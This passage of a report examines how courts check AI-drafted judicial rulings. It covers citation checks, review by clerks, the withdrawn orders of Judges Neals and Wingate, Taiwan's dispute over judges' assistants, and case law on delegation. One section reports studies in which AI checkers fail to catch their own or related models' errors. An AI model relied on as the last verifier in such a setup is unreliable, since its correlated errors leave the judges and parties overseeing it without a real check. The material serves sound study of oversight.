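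This kind of flag is much weaker evidence than a failed citation lookup. The past cases may match the new one in everything the database records but differ in the fact that mattered, or the earlier courts may have been wrong. In *论人工智能时代量刑规范化的实体进路*, an article on consistent sentencing, Wang Yijue (2025) argues that an accurate prediction of a sentence is not necessarily a just sentence, and warns that software meant to assist judges could end up dominating them. A judge who has to explain every departure might well find it easier to stay within the range.

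The search for similar cases can also find a controlling precedent that the draft omits, which may be more useful to a reviewer. None of the other checks would do this. *From Process to Evidence* reports that a New York judge identified "jurisdictional slippage", such as ignoring binding appeals decisions, as a major problem in AI-generated filings.

### Checks on rulings that judges wrote themselves

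Some judges use AI only to check their own writing. Lord Justice Birss, of the Court of Appeal in England, uploads each finished judgment to the judiciary's secure chatbot to check for inconsistencies, according to Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says* (2026). He says, without giving figures, that the chatbot isn't always correct but often finds places where he could be clearer, and that it takes seconds to do what a clerk or assistant could also do.

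This is a more comfortable use of AI than drafting because Birss has already decided the case and worked out the reasons. He can quickly tell whether a flag is right, so a false alarm wastes little of his time.

South Korea's courts also plan to have AI help judges check draft rulings for logical errors and awkward phrasing, according to The Korea Times' *AI expected to streamline dockets, reduce backlogs in Korean courts*. Their administrative body is testing a research platform that draws on every ruling since 2013. A second phase would add summaries of the parties' filings, and the draft checks would come in later phases. As of early 2026, the checks were still only planned, so there were no results to assess.

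In 2022, Chen reported in the South China Morning Post, citing an article by an official of the Supreme People's Court, that the software of China's national court system "alters perceived human errors" in verdicts. Chen does not make clear whether a judge approves each change, which matters because correcting a name is very different from correcting a defendant's sentence.

*A BERT-Based Model for Legal Document Proofreading* (2024) describes a Chinese proofreading system that has separate modules for grammar and spelling and does not assess the law. People who type Chinese by sound can easily pick the wrong character with the same pronunciation, so the spelling module considers how similar two characters sound before making a correction. This helps it catch typing errors without changing words that were right.

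### When the checker and the drafter share a model

If a model drafts a decision that wrongly gives the deadline for an appeal as 30days, it may approve the error when asked to check the draft, and a second model may approve it too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

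Automated checks seem to be less reliable when the same model writes the draft and checks it. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that six AI models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers to questions about medical images than those of other models, even though they weren't told which model had produced each answer. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at spotting errors in mathematical solutions when the solutions were its own. All three models tested as checkers were also worse at spotting errors in the work of stronger models, so the mistakes that remain in drafts may get harder to catch as drafting improves.

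Buying the checker from another company should help, but only partly. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared how ordinary language models and a different type of model, built to make decisions, grade text. The language models repeated nearly all of the decision model's confident errors. Asking several models to vote has the same weakness. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that when models make the same error consistently, there is no contradiction for a check to find. None of these studies used court rulings, but there is no obvious reason law would be an exception.

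A checker that runs on the same model as the drafter can still be useful if it does something the drafter did not. According to *VeriHarness* (2026), it can concentrate on one claim at a time, look up evidence the drafter never opened, follow a checklist written by people, or compare several drafts of the same text and investigate where they disagree. In the appeal example, a checker that opened the full rule would have a good chance of finding the 60-day period for cases against federal agencies, while one that only reread the draft would not.

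Some drafting products include a checker, such as Deep Verify in Learned Hand's product, so a court should ask the vendor which model does the checking and which sources it opens. It is safest to use a conventional program instead of an AI model for every check that such a program can do. The Default Assistant uses GPT-4.1 to select quotations and write recommendations, but it uses a text search to determine whether each quotation exists.

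## Checks by law clerks, research attorneys and technical staff

Before a draft reaches the judge, someone has to work through the flags from the automated check, usually a law clerk or research attorney. Technical staff maintain the tool and seldom have a reason to read its output.

### What technical staff control

Before a court adopts a drafting tool, its technical staff find out where the vendor stores court documents and who can see them. They decide which files the tool and each employee may open, and they keep logs of who used the tool and when. An engineer can do all of this without reading the drafts. In New York, for example, the technology division's approval covers only technological safety. New York is only one state, though, and in a small court the person who runs the computers may also do other jobs.

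A secure tool can still produce a bad ruling. In 2025, two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew faulty orders that their staff had prepared with the help of AI. In letters that October, Neals (2025) and Wingate (2025) both stressed that no confidential information had been exposed. Neals's intern had no access to any, and Wingate's clerk entered none.

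But some technical settings do affect the text of a draft. Suppose that Harlow Freight's time records are under seal and the drafting tool has no permission to open sealed files. The draft would leave the records out, and a clerk who didn't know about the setting might assume that the tool had read them and found nothing useful. With every draft, technical staff could send the clerk a list, taken from the logs, of the files the tool opened. They should also tell chambers when the vendor changes the underlying AI model, because the new model may make different errors from those the court has learned to expect.

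### What clerks and research attorneys already do

Law clerks' duties vary from judge to judge, according to the Federal Judicial Center's handbook. Research attorneys' duties are easier to establish because California's courts advertise the jobs. Alameda County Superior Court expects its senior research attorneys to review case files and exhibits, research lawyers' citations, and write memos that assess each side's arguments and recommend a decision. Placer County's research attorneys also discuss the case with the judge and draft a memo or tentative ruling, according to *Legal Research Attorney*, GoInhouse's copy of the court's job advertisement. Tuolumne County Superior Court (2026) has its research attorney help prepare and post tentative rulings.

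These lawyers do much more than technical screening. When they recommend a decision, they have already attempted a substantive review, and the judge reads the case knowing what they recommended. The judge may give the recommendation weight because an experienced lawyer has thought the problem through. It deserves less weight if an AI tool wrote it and the lawyer only checked it, so the judge needs to know when that has happened.

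Alameda's citation duty, as worded, applies to the lawyers' citations. That made sense when the research attorney had found the cases cited in the court's own draft. An AI draft may cite cases that nobody at the court has opened, so a court that uses AI drafts should explicitly extend the duty to the citations in those drafts.

Clerks and research attorneys can also check a draft for completeness. They list every argument and request in the parties' papers, then mark where the draft addresses each one. This is the easiest way to find an argument missing from the draft, but it doesn't show whether the draft's answers are right. The Ruiz draft would have passed this check because it included a response to her argument about the altered records.

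### The procedures Judges Neals and Wingate reported

Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to both judges on 6 October 2025 to ask whether AI had played a part in their withdrawn orders. They replied through the administrative office of the federal courts, Neals on 20 October and Wingate a day later.

Both chambers already had a process in which every draft opinion was supposed to go through "several levels of review", including citation-checking software. The software contains AI, so law clerks were meant to verify its results. The judges described this practice in almost identical sentences, which makes the letters rather weak evidence of how either chambers worked day to day. Each judge said that an early draft went onto the docket by mistake before it had been through the process.

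Neals had banned his staff from using generative AI to research or draft opinions, but only orally. A law school intern used ChatGPT for legal research anyway, without telling anyone. FedScoop's *Use of Perplexity, ChatGPT behind error-ridden orders, federal judges say* attributes the AI use in both chambers to law clerks, but Neals stated in his letter that the user in his chambers was an intern. He has since put the ban in writing and applied it to all clerks and interns until the federal courts adopt a permanent policy. He also reported "further enhancing" the levels of review, but did not describe the changes.

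In Wingate's chambers, a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to compile public information from the docket as a basis for the draft. A second law clerk must now independently review every draft opinion, order and memorandum decision before it goes to Wingate. Chambers staff also print every cited case from Westlaw and attach the copies to the final draft. Wingate did not announce a ban on AI.

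### What each step would catch, and what it costs

A written ban adds almost no work per draft, but it can only discourage errors, not find them. Neals's intern had already broken both an oral ban and the law school's strict policy, so a written rule will mainly help with people who never heard the oral one or misunderstood it. A ban could even make errors harder to find, because an intern who uses a banned tool has a good reason to keep quiet, and a reviewer who believes no AI was involved may not look for invented cases. It therefore seems wise to combine any ban with a requirement that every draft come with a list of the tools used on it, including ordinary research products.

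The scope of Neals's ban is also partly unclear. He distinguished between generating content with AI and using common research tools that have AI built in, which he considers unavoidable. But some of those tools now write answers to legal questions, with citations, so a new intern could reasonably wonder whether copying a paragraph from one counts as research or drafting.

Printing the cited cases is a crude but effective test for fabricated citations, because a case that doesn't exist can't be printed. It also exposes a citation that combines one case's name with another's number, provided that someone looks at the first page. The judge can then use the printouts to check doubtful passages quickly. They don't help with a precedent that the draft should have cited but didn't, or with mistakes about the evidence. According to FedScoop, the errors in the withdrawn orders included references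 to parties who weren't in the case. The printouts wouldn't reveal those errors, but a clerk who compared the draft with the docket sheet would notice them.

The value of the second clerk depends on what "independent" means, which Wingate didn't define. The clerk might only repeat the citation check, or might read the parties' briefs first and then test the draft against them. In the Ruiz case, a clerk who only repeated the citation check would confirm that the remaining citations were real and pass the draft. A clerk who started with the complaint and Ruiz's response would have a fair chance of asking why the draft decided a motion to dismiss on the question of proof.

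If a draft cites 20 cases, the second clerk can confirm that they all exist in about 20 minutes, and printing them might take another half an hour. Reading them all closely would take about ten hours. Calaveras Superior Court's *Legal Research Attorney*, an advertisement for a temporary contractor to research motions and draft tentative rulings, offers $55 an hour. At that rate, the lookup costs about $18 and the close reading $550. Clerks are on salaries, so for most chambers the main effect is to delay the clerks' other work. A sensible compromise is to look up every case but read closely only those on which the outcome depends, perhaps three or four of the 20.

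None of these steps directly addresses the failure that both judges described. If a draft can reach the docket without review, another level of review won't necessarily stop it. Neither judge reported a new control on docketing itself, such as a rule that the clerk of court won't enter an order without a signed record of the checks. Following such a rule would take a minute or two per order, and based on the judges' accounts, it's probably the step most likely to have prevented both incidents.

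### Where staff checks can fail

The person who prompts the AI is often the person who checks the draft. NAICJA's *Tribal Court Guide to Judicial Clerkships*, published by the association of American Indian court judges, describes a clerk who may write the first draft and help with proofreading and citation checks. This overlap is a familiar and fairly mild problem when people write drafts without AI, but it is more serious with AI because the clerk's choices shape the whole draft. A clerk who forgets to upload one of Ruiz's exhibits, or who asks the tool to explain why her claim is late, will probably miss the same mistake when checking the draft. Wingate's second clerk is a good remedy if that clerk sees the prompt and the list of uploaded files as well as the draft.

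A judge with only one clerk can't have a second clerk check the draft. The clerk could at least check it against the parties' papers instead of the notes used to write the prompt, preferably a day or two later. Larger courts have more options. Los Angeles County Superior Court employs supervising research attorneys who oversee the daily work of other research attorneys and law clerks. But they also draft tentative rulings, so they are unlikely to have time to review everyone else's drafts in full.

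Interns are a particular risk because they are temporary, inexperienced and keen to impress. They can also easily use tools the court hasn't approved, such as ChatGPT on a phone, and the logs of approved products don't record that use. Judges may know little about it, as some admitted in the Northwestern survey. A supervisor can make hidden AI use less dangerous by asking the intern to hand in a copy of every case with the research and to explain aloud what two or three of them decided, which is easy for someone who has read them.

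A judge may also take a clerk's approval to mean that somebody has read the cases, and a thick stack of printouts makes that mistake easier. The clerk can prevent it with a short note that covers the gaps as well as the checks. For the Ruiz draft, an honest note would have been:

> I looked up all four citations and removed one that I couldn't find. The quotations match their sources. I recalculated the delay from the dates in the complaint. I have not read the cited cases in full or considered whether the draft applies the right test.

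The last sentence tells the judge exactly where to start.

Over the longer term, AI drafting may also weaken reviewers' skills, because courts have traditionally trained reviewers by having them draft. GoInhouse's *Research Attorney I/II/III* (2026), a copy of a Sacramento court's advertisement, describes the usual path, in which new research attorneys start by researching and drafting under close supervision, then gain independence with experience. If AI writes the first drafts, newcomers will spend their early years checking text before they have learned how hard it is to write a sound ruling. They may never learn to notice when an argument is missing, a skill that comes partly from having to construct such arguments themselves.

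This prediction could be wrong. Checking also trains people, as it did the earliest law clerks, but those clerks worked for judges who mostly wrote their own opinions, so at least one person in chambers kept practising writing them. A court could hedge by having each junior draft, say, one ruling in five without AI. If the AI drafted the same ruling separately, the court could compare the two drafts and also learn about the tool's errors.

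### Taiwan's dispute over judges' assistants

Taiwan offers evidence of how judges delegate drafting when no AI is involved. Its courts employ judges' assistants on one-year contracts. Yang Hsiao-wen (2022) lists the assistants' official duties in *法官助理是什麼？*, an introduction to the job. These include reviewing cases for procedural faults, analysing legal questions, organising the parties' claims and evidence, and proofreading judgments, but not drafting them.

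Many assistants draft judgments anyway. On 4 June 2026, the Judicial Reform Foundation, a Taiwanese campaign group, held a press conference to demand rules for the practice. Wang Yang-yu (2026), reporting for Taiwan's Central News Agency, described the foundation's claim that some judges give an assistant the entire case file, let the assistant form a view and write the judgment, and then issue it unchanged. The foundation calls this outsourcing the trial and wants it strictly banned. Court slang for it is "full delivery", a term borrowed from the stock market.

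The foundation argues that a judge must personally reach a conclusion on the evidence but may then give an assistant the reasons to write up. According to Newtalk's *盼改善司法過勞* (2026), the most detailed account of the press conference, the foundation believes the lack of rules also hurts conscientious judges. Some don't know how to give instructions for a draft, and others avoid delegating because colleagues might think them lazy.

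Under its proposed rule, a judge who asks an assistant to draft a judgment would have to provide the main points of the ruling and the reasons for them. The assistant would have to record what the judge provided and keep every version of the text in an electronic form that a third party could inspect.

The proposal worried the assistants. The foundation said it didn't want to relieve judges by giving assistants more work, and acknowledged that courts already use assistants to fill in for missing court clerks, ushers and interpreters. Puma Shen, a member of parliament, had introduced a bill to make drafting one of the assistants' official duties. 自由時報's *法官助理草擬裁判書掀議 司改會提4訴求籲改善勞權* (2026) reports that the foundation urged Shen and other legislators to include the record-keeping requirements as well. In July, the Judicial Yuan, which runs Taiwan's courts, was preparing to send parliament its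 own bill to amend the same law. The Central News Agency described it as a response to the heavy workload of court clerks and bailiffs.

The foundation is an advocacy group, and it gave no figure for how many judges hand over whole cases. Its more basic claim, that assistants routinely draft, is better supported. According to Newtalk, two studies in a 2021 judicial research yearbook reached the same conclusion. Taiwan's official job description included proofreading but not drafting, and practice moved away from it without any formal decision. A court that allows AI only for research could end up using it for drafting in the same way.

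An AI tool would make it easier for a judge to hand over the writing of a whole judgment without giving any instructions. An assistant given only the file needs time and may ask questions or complain, while an AI system can produce a finished-looking judgment in minutes. But an AI tool would also make the proposed record much easier to keep, because software can automatically save the judge's instructions and every later edit.

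Such a record can show that a judge gave no reasons before the draft existed, which is strong evidence of outsourcing. How carefully the judge read the draft remains unknown, since a judge who changes nothing may have studied every line. The Taiwanese version also depends on whether an assistant with a one-year contract is willing to document that the judge gave no instructions.

### Who does, checks and answers for each task

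A judge who delegates checks to staff is still responsible to the parties and the public for the ruling, and the staff are responsible to the judge. Wingate blamed a lapse in human oversight and took action over his law clerk's conduct, but he also wrote, "It is my job to ensure the veracity of all cases cited".

The following division of labour, which is a suggestion and not any court's rule, would suit a judge with at least two clerks. It combines New York's vetting of tools, Wingate's second clerk and the duties that California's courts advertise, with a few additions to cover the gaps.

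| Task | Who does it | Who checks it | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the tool and its data security | Technical staff | Court administrators | Court leadership |
| Set access rights and keep logs | Technical staff | The clerk, using a list of the files the tool opened | Court leadership |
| Decide whether the tool suits a type of case | Judges and research attorneys | The same group, using a log of past errors | The judge who uses it |
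| Choose the files and write the prompt | Law clerk or research attorney | Second clerk | Judge |
| Look up citations and compare quotations | Law clerk, with software | Second clerk | Judge |
| Read the cited cases | A clerk whom the judge has named | Judge, for the cases that decide the outcome | Judge |
| Compare the facts with the record | Law clerk or research attorney | Second clerk, then the judge for disputed facts | Judge |
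| Match the draft to every argument | Second clerk, starting from the briefs | Judge | Judge |
| Decide the outcome and the reasons | Judge | The parties, if they see a tentative ruling, or an appeals court | Judge |
| Enter the order on the docket | Clerk of court | A law clerk, who confirms that it is the signed version | Clerk of court for the entry, judge for the order |

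## What the judge reviews and decides

After a clerk has checked the citations, the judge must still decide whether the ruling is right. In *FJL v TGO*, for example, a family case from Johannesburg, three appeal judges had to review a ruling whose citations they could not trust. Wright (2026) decided the appeal with the agreement of one colleague. The third judge, Ingrid Opperman, reached the same result in a much longer separate judgment.

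The case concerned a divorced father who had agreed to pay for his two children's private school. He stopped paying in March 2025, the school ended their enrolment that October, and in November he asked the High Court to move them to a cheaper public school. An acting (temporary) judge refused and ordered that they stay. In March 2026, the acting judge ruled that this order would apply while the father appealed further. This second ruling contained about a dozen citation errors. Some quotations combined passages from different cases, and five paragraphs cited a case that did not exist, *Lubbe v Volkswagon SA*.

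### The parts of a substantive review

The judge first reads the parts of the record that could change the outcome. On a motion to dismiss, these are mainly the complaint and both sides' arguments. After a trial, they are the testimony and exhibits on the facts still in dispute. Choosing them from the parties' papers is safer than choosing them from the draft, because a judge relying on the draft would have no reason to open a document it doesn't mention. Opperman went back to the father's payment history. In September 2023 he was 162,252 rand behind, and a month later he proposed taking the children to Europe on flights costing 623,237 rand. She also relied on a letter in which his former lawyer wrote that affordability was not in dispute.

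The judge then tests each finding by asking what evidence supports it, what contradicts it, and which is more convincing. Findings about a witness's credibility have to match the judge's own view, since no document can confirm them.

The legal test can be harder to settle. To keep the order in force during the appeal, the mother had to show that the circumstances were exceptional, that the children would suffer irreparable harm without the order, and that keeping it would not irreparably harm the father. Wright and Opperman disagreed about what "exceptional" means, which no database lookup could have settled. Wright took it to mean sufficiently important to the children, even if such disputes are common. Opperman thought this conflicted with a higher court's view that the word means out of the ordinary. She reasoned that children change schools every day, but this father had created a crisis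 just before the school year began.

The judge must also check that the ruling answers the parties' arguments. The father complained, among other things, that neither parent had formally asked for the order the acting judge made. Neither had, but Opperman held that a court protecting children need not confine itself to the parents' requests. Wright, in 20 short paragraphs, did not discuss the point. A judge can reasonably leave out an argument that would not affect the result, but has to decide which arguments those are. If an AI draft omits one and no one notices, the judge has not made that decision.

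Finally, the judge decides the outcome and checks that the reasons lead to it. All three judges upheld the acting judge's order. His ruling therefore had the right result but unreliable citations, the reverse of the Ruiz draft.

### Two orders of work

A judge can decide the case first and give the AI the outcome and reasons to write up, or have the AI propose an outcome with reasons and then review the proposal. The judge should ask the same questions either way, but when the AI proposes first, its draft has already suggested the answers.

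Arbitration, in which the parties use a private decision-maker, is a clear example of the second order. Milo (2026) reports in *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* that parties to small construction disputes that need no witnesses have been able to use an AI arbitrator from the American Arbitration Association since November 2025. The tool summarises the submissions, the parties check the summary, and the tool drafts a decision for a trained human arbitrator to review and finalise. The parties can choose this arrangement because arbitration depends on consent, but people in court usually have no such choice.

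Some courts do not let judges use AI to draft their reasons. *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (Lee, 2026) reports that Quebec's guidelines bar this but let judges use AI to revise text they have already written.

### Schlegel's ten phases

Schlegel's ten-phase guide to the first order of work is the fullest one published. It is written for an appeals court, where the losing side lists the mistakes it thinks the trial court made, but trial judges can adapt it to routine motions.

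1. Chambers read the briefs and the record without AI, do some preliminary research, choose a direction for the analysis and decide whether the case suits AI at all.
2. The AI writes a neutral memo on the facts, the issues and each side's arguments. The sample prompts forbid legal conclusions, and one asks which facts the parties dispute.
3. Chambers question the AI to find out whether it has understood the case. They ask for the strongest argument for the trial court's ruling, then the best counterargument, and for any facts that one party emphasises and the other ignores.
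4. Chambers record the AI's mistakes and the kinds of argument it handled badly.
5. Once the judge has taken a position, the AI writes a first draft. The sample prompt states the outcome and leaves a blank for the reasons.
6. Chambers revise the draft with the AI, using the judge's earlier rulings as models of style.
7. The AI looks for doubtful citations, overstated facts and faulty logic. It also checks whether the court has the power to hear the case and has applied the right standard of review, meaning how readily it may overturn the trial court.
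8. Chambers run the draft through a citation checker such as Westlaw's or Lexis's. A person then confirms that the record supports every factual statement and that the draft deals with every alleged mistake.
9. Each month, chambers check whether AI saved time and compare AI-assisted rulings with the others for consistency.
10. Chambers keep a library of prompts that worked, which is optional.

The blank in phase 5 is probably the most useful safeguard, because a judge who can't fill it in isn't ready for a draft. The judge in Ruiz's case would have to type something like "deny the motion, because the court must accept her claim that Harlow altered the records, and the two years do not run while an employer hides the wrongdoing".

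The workflow is less strict than it looks about having the judge decide first. Phase 1 requires only a direction, so the judge may read the AI's memo before settling on an outcome. Even a memo without conclusions can steer the judge by what it includes. If the memo on Ruiz's case had a page on the missed deadline and one line on the altered records, the judge might start with the wrong idea of what mattered.

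The guide also has no step in which the judge reconsiders the outcome after reading the finished draft. The AI checks the logic in phase 7, while the human review in phase 8 concentrates on the record, the citations and whether the draft covers everything. The guide doesn't require the judge to do this review herself. It could easily be improved by having the judge compare the finished draft with the reasons she typed in phase 5 and ask whether those reasons still persuade her.

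Schlegel recommends starting with small matters, warns that AI tools may struggle with large records, and advises against relying on them to interpret controlling precedent. The guide reports no results on whether chambers that follow it make fewer mistakes.

In Schlegel's court-wide version, the software would not let the AI summarise a case until a clerk or staff lawyer certifies that they have done an initial analysis. A tired clerk could still certify this without having read the briefs. Before the court issues a ruling, a model trained on its past opinions would look for earlier decisions on the same issue, so that the court doesn't contradict itself by accident.

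### How a draft influences the judge who reads it

Suppose Ruiz's judge opens the AI draft before the complaint. She reads that the claim is nine days late and that Ruiz has offered no proof that Harlow altered the records. She then looks for proof in the complaint, finds none and concludes that the draft is right. She has read the complaint carefully, but the draft has anchored her to the wrong question, which is whether the complaint contains proof.

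Automation bias can lead the judge to check less. For example, she sees that the clerk has verified a quotation about proof, remembers that the last thirty drafts were fine, and doesn't open the quoted case. The risk is probably greatest in difficult cases, where a judge who is unsure has more reason to rely on a confidently worded draft and the AI may also be more likely to make mistakes.

Some people in Los Angeles, where judges are testing a drafting tool called Learned Hand, have raised the same concern. *Keep humans on the bench* (Kralik, 2026), a column by a retired judge of the court there, reports that District Attorney Nathan Hochman feared reviewing computer-written rulings could "predispose" a judge to a result. An anonymous judge worried that a draft would act as an anchor the judge would have to overcome. These are predictions by experienced people, and measuring the effect takes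 experiments.

Deciding the case before reading the draft protects the judge from adopting the draft's outcome, but the judge may still miss a flaw in their own reasoning. Judges sometimes say that an opinion "won't write", meaning that the conclusion seemed right until they tried to justify it. A person who writes the reasons has to confront any gap in them, but an AI system can usually produce a fluent paragraph for either side, so its draft may hide the gap from the judge.

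Suppose Harlow argues that it hid nothing, because Ruiz's monthly payslips showed the missing hours. The judge has told the AI to deny the motion but has overlooked this argument. The AI writes that the payslips were too vague to alert an ordinary worker. That answer may be correct, but the judge hasn't considered it, and it reads just like the reasons she supplied. She decided to deny the motion, but she hasn't decided every issue the denial depends on.

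One of Schlegel's prompts deals with this well by telling the AI to list any alleged mistakes the draft omits and ask the judge how to address each one. A drafting tool could also highlight every reason that didn't come from the judge's instructions, which would show Ruiz's judge that the sentence about payslips was new.

Deciding first also has a drawback. A judge who orders a draft denying the motion gets the case for denial, and polished reasons for a wrong decision may make it harder to abandon. Reading the AI's proposal first at least gives the judge a chance to see an answer they hadn't thought of. As a compromise, the judge could write down a provisional outcome and brief reasons, then open a proposal that the AI prepared without seeing them. If the two disagreed, the judge would go back to the record. This takes longer than either order, so it makes most sense in close cases. Agreement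 would offer only modest reassurance, because the judge and the AI may have relied on the same misleading brief.

### When adopting a draft becomes delegation

Courts have long had to decide whether a judge who adopts someone else's text has still decided the case. One such dispute concerned an arbitration award. Milo, then a trainee lawyer in South Africa, wrote the first draft in 1999 for the arbitrator, Peter Reynolds. The draft followed Reynolds's views and directions, and Reynolds then restructured it and made substantive edits. The losing company learned of this from his detailed bill and claimed that he had delegated the decision.

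South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal rejected the claim. The parties had agreed that an assistant would do substantive work, which could include writing a first draft under the arbitrator's direction. The court held that the question was "whether the arbitrator exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues".

Courts in North America have also tolerated judges copying from one of the parties. In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), a woman sued a city in North Carolina for sex discrimination after it gave a job to a man. The trial judge issued a short memo that ruled in her favour and set out the main findings, then asked her lawyer to draft fuller ones. The city had a chance to object, and the judge's final version differed from the lawyer's. The US Supreme Court criticised judges who copy the winner's findings wholesale. But it held that even copied findings are the trial court's own,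 and that an appeals court may overturn them only if they are clearly wrong.

The copying was more extreme in *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital* (2013), a Canadian case about a baby who suffered brain damage at birth. The trial judge had copied 321 of the judgment's 368 paragraphs almost word for word from the family's submissions. Canada's Supreme Court held that this alone was not enough to set the judgment aside. Courts presume that judges do their job, so a challenger must show that a reasonable person would conclude that the judge had not considered the issues and decided them independently. The trial judge had rejected some of the family's arguments, which suggested independent thought. The Supreme Court then reviewed the findings on their merits and overturned some.

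These rulings help a judge who decides first and has AI write up the reasons. The judge in *Anderson* had announced the result before the lawyer drafted anything, and Reynolds had given his views and edited the draft. A judge who receives a proposed outcome from an AI tool and signs it unchanged may still have decided the case, since a careful reader can agree with every word of a draft, but would have little evidence of that if someone objected.

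Copying from an AI draft is also much harder to detect than copying from a party's submissions. The family's submissions in *Cojocaru* were in the court file, so anyone could compare them with the judgment. An AI draft normally stays in chambers. In *FJL v TGO*, the father's lawyers found the citation errors shortly before the appeal hearing, and a law librarian and a court researcher confirmed them. Opperman thought AI was the most plausible explanation for the non-existent *Lubbe* case, but she made no finding that the acting judge had used it and considered it improper to ask him privately.

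She wrote that if AI had generated the reasoning and "the true decision maker was a machine", she would have found that the ruling violated the father's rights under section 34 of South Africa's constitution, which gives people the right to have a court decide their disputes in a fair public hearing. She accepted that a judge may use AI for research, summaries and help with drafting, provided that the judge verifies the output. She rejected AI as the decision-maker or "verifier of last instance".

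That last phrase seems to rule out an arrangement that might look safe, in which one AI system writes the draft, another approves it, and the judge signs because the second found no problems. In that case no person has checked the reasoning, even though nobody formally asked a machine to decide the case.

Webber Wentzel's *The right to a human judge* points out that Opperman's remarks are not binding because the result did not depend on them. Her two colleagues declined to discuss AI. Milo, a partner at the same law firm, still calls hers the leading judicial discussion of the subject in the common law world. Her view also fits the Constitutional Court's earlier ruling in *Vodacom v Makate* that a fair hearing includes a duty to consider the case properly. Webber Wentzel infers that even a judgment written by a judge could be machine-made if the judge relied so heavily on AI that no real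 consideration took place.

Someone who suspects this would struggle to prove it. South African courts keep judges' deliberations confidential and presume that judges honour their oath unless there is cogent evidence otherwise. Milo mentions reports that a Quebec court inferred delegation from invented cases in an arbitrator's award and set the award aside. Good technical screening would have removed those cases, and with them the evidence of delegation. A court that improves its citation checks should therefore also save the judge's instructions and the successive drafts, as campaigners in Taiwan want for judgments written by assistants.

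The courts also disagree about what to do with a ruling that relies on fake cases. In July 2026, India's Supreme Court held that such a ruling is "no decision in the eyes of the law", even if the fake material did not affect the result. Opperman quoted this but decided the question afresh using genuine law, confirmed the order, and treated the acting judge's conduct as a separate disciplinary matter. The Indian rule is a stronger deterrent, but in the Johannesburg case it would have cancelled an order that all three judges considered correct and left the children's schooling uncertain in the middle of the year.

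### The dispute over AI-written opinions

If a judge really has decided the case, it is less obvious why anyone should object to AI writing the opinion. The American law professor Lawrence Lessig, who does not use AI to write, criticised the shaming of people who do in *Against AI-shaming* (Lessig, 2026). In December he turned to the rise of AI-written judicial opinions in *Against AI-Shaming v2* (Lessig, 2026). His general argument, quoted in *A quote from Lawrence Lessig* (Willison, 2026), is that important people routinely have others write for them, and everyone knows it and ignores it. He argues that if society is going to shame ordinary people for using AI, it should also shame the powerful for using staff.

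In the courts, this is a good argument that judges needn't be embarrassed to use AI for drafting. Law clerks write most first drafts in the US federal courts, and the decisions are issued under the judge's name. It would be odd to condemn a judge merely because an AI tool, rather than a clerk, turned the judge's reasons into prose. But the argument is about fairness to writers, and so about whether the judge deserves credit for the prose. The losing party has a larger concern, because they are entitled to a judge's decision, whoever wrote the words.

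Kralik has this second concern in mind when he argues that California law makes judging a human job, since the state's constitution and statutes require judges to be people and give them a duty to decide cases. The Los Angeles court agrees. Riff, a supervising judge there, wrote in a published reply, *Los Angeles Superior Court* (2026), that human judges will always make the decisions. The law Kralik cites settles who must decide, but it doesn't obviously forbid a judge from signing a machine's draft, just as it doesn't forbid signing one written by staff.

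His objections to comparing an AI tool with a law clerk are more persuasive. A judge can train a clerk, question the clerk's work and stop relying on a clerk who does it badly. Kralik's last research attorney knew his views well enough to work as an extension of his own approach. He discarded the work of some others because he "didn't need a third bad brief". A judge can discard an AI draft just as easily, but may find it harder to tell which ones to discard if every draft is equally polished.

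Kralik also worries that one program's misreading of a case could spread through a whole trial court. When a clerk misreads a case, the mistake usually affects one judge's rulings, and other judges may read the case differently. If a hundred judges use the same tool, they could all get the same wrong reading, and appeals courts would see less of the disagreement that helps them settle new questions. Slaw, a Canadian legal magazine, published a related argument that AI judgment-writing could narrow and flatten the common law, the body of law that judges develop through their decisions. Having judges decide before the AI drafts only partly prevents this, because the tool can still supply its usual reading of a case when it writes up their reasons.

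Supporters of these tools reply that the alternative is an overworked judge rather than a careful one. Klapper, the founder of Learned Hand, told CalMatters in an interview carried by LAist that courts can't hire fast enough and that every judge needs an AI clerk. He accepts that the product may be biased but argues that people can test it for bias, which he considers an advantage over human judges. He has an obvious commercial interest, but his point about testing is fair. A court can run the same case through a tool twice, changing only the party's name, which it can't easily do with a judge.

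Kralik would rather hire people, and estimates the shortage at 100 judges or more. He wants courts to stop paying to develop such programs, to disclose their use, to let any judge refuse them, and to avoid tools that the parties can't examine. Disclosure is the easiest of these to adopt, but according to LAist, the Los Angeles and Riverside courts require it only for documents written entirely with generative AI. Read literally, that rule wouldn't apply to a judge who changed one sentence of an AI draft. If courts disclosed that AI wrote a first draft, they would also face Lessig's question of why they don't disclose when clerks do. It would be more useful for courts to tell the parties whether the judge had settled on the outcome before seeing a draft, whether a clerk or AI wrote it.

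## Drafting systems in use in Los Angeles, Shenzhen, Taiwan and Brazil

The drafting systems that courts have built or bought differ in when the judge decides the outcome. The systems in Shenzhen and Taiwan are designed for the judge to decide first and the software to then write up the reasons. In Los Angeles, the software can prepare a ruling from the parties' papers, apparently before the judge has taken a position. Brazil's courts have several tools, which produce anything from a short summary to a full ruling. Officials in all four places say that a judge reviews the draft, but none of the courts appears to have published how often that review catches a mistake.

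### Los Angeles and Riverside

In February 2026, the Los Angeles County Superior Court began testing a tool from Learned Hand, a company founded in 2024 by Shlomo Klapper, a former federal law clerk. According to CalMatters' *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (2026), the tool combines AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the contract is worth about $314,000. Six civil judges and their research attorneys are using it, in a court with nearly 600 judges and other judicial officers. The court expects the pilot to run into early 2027.

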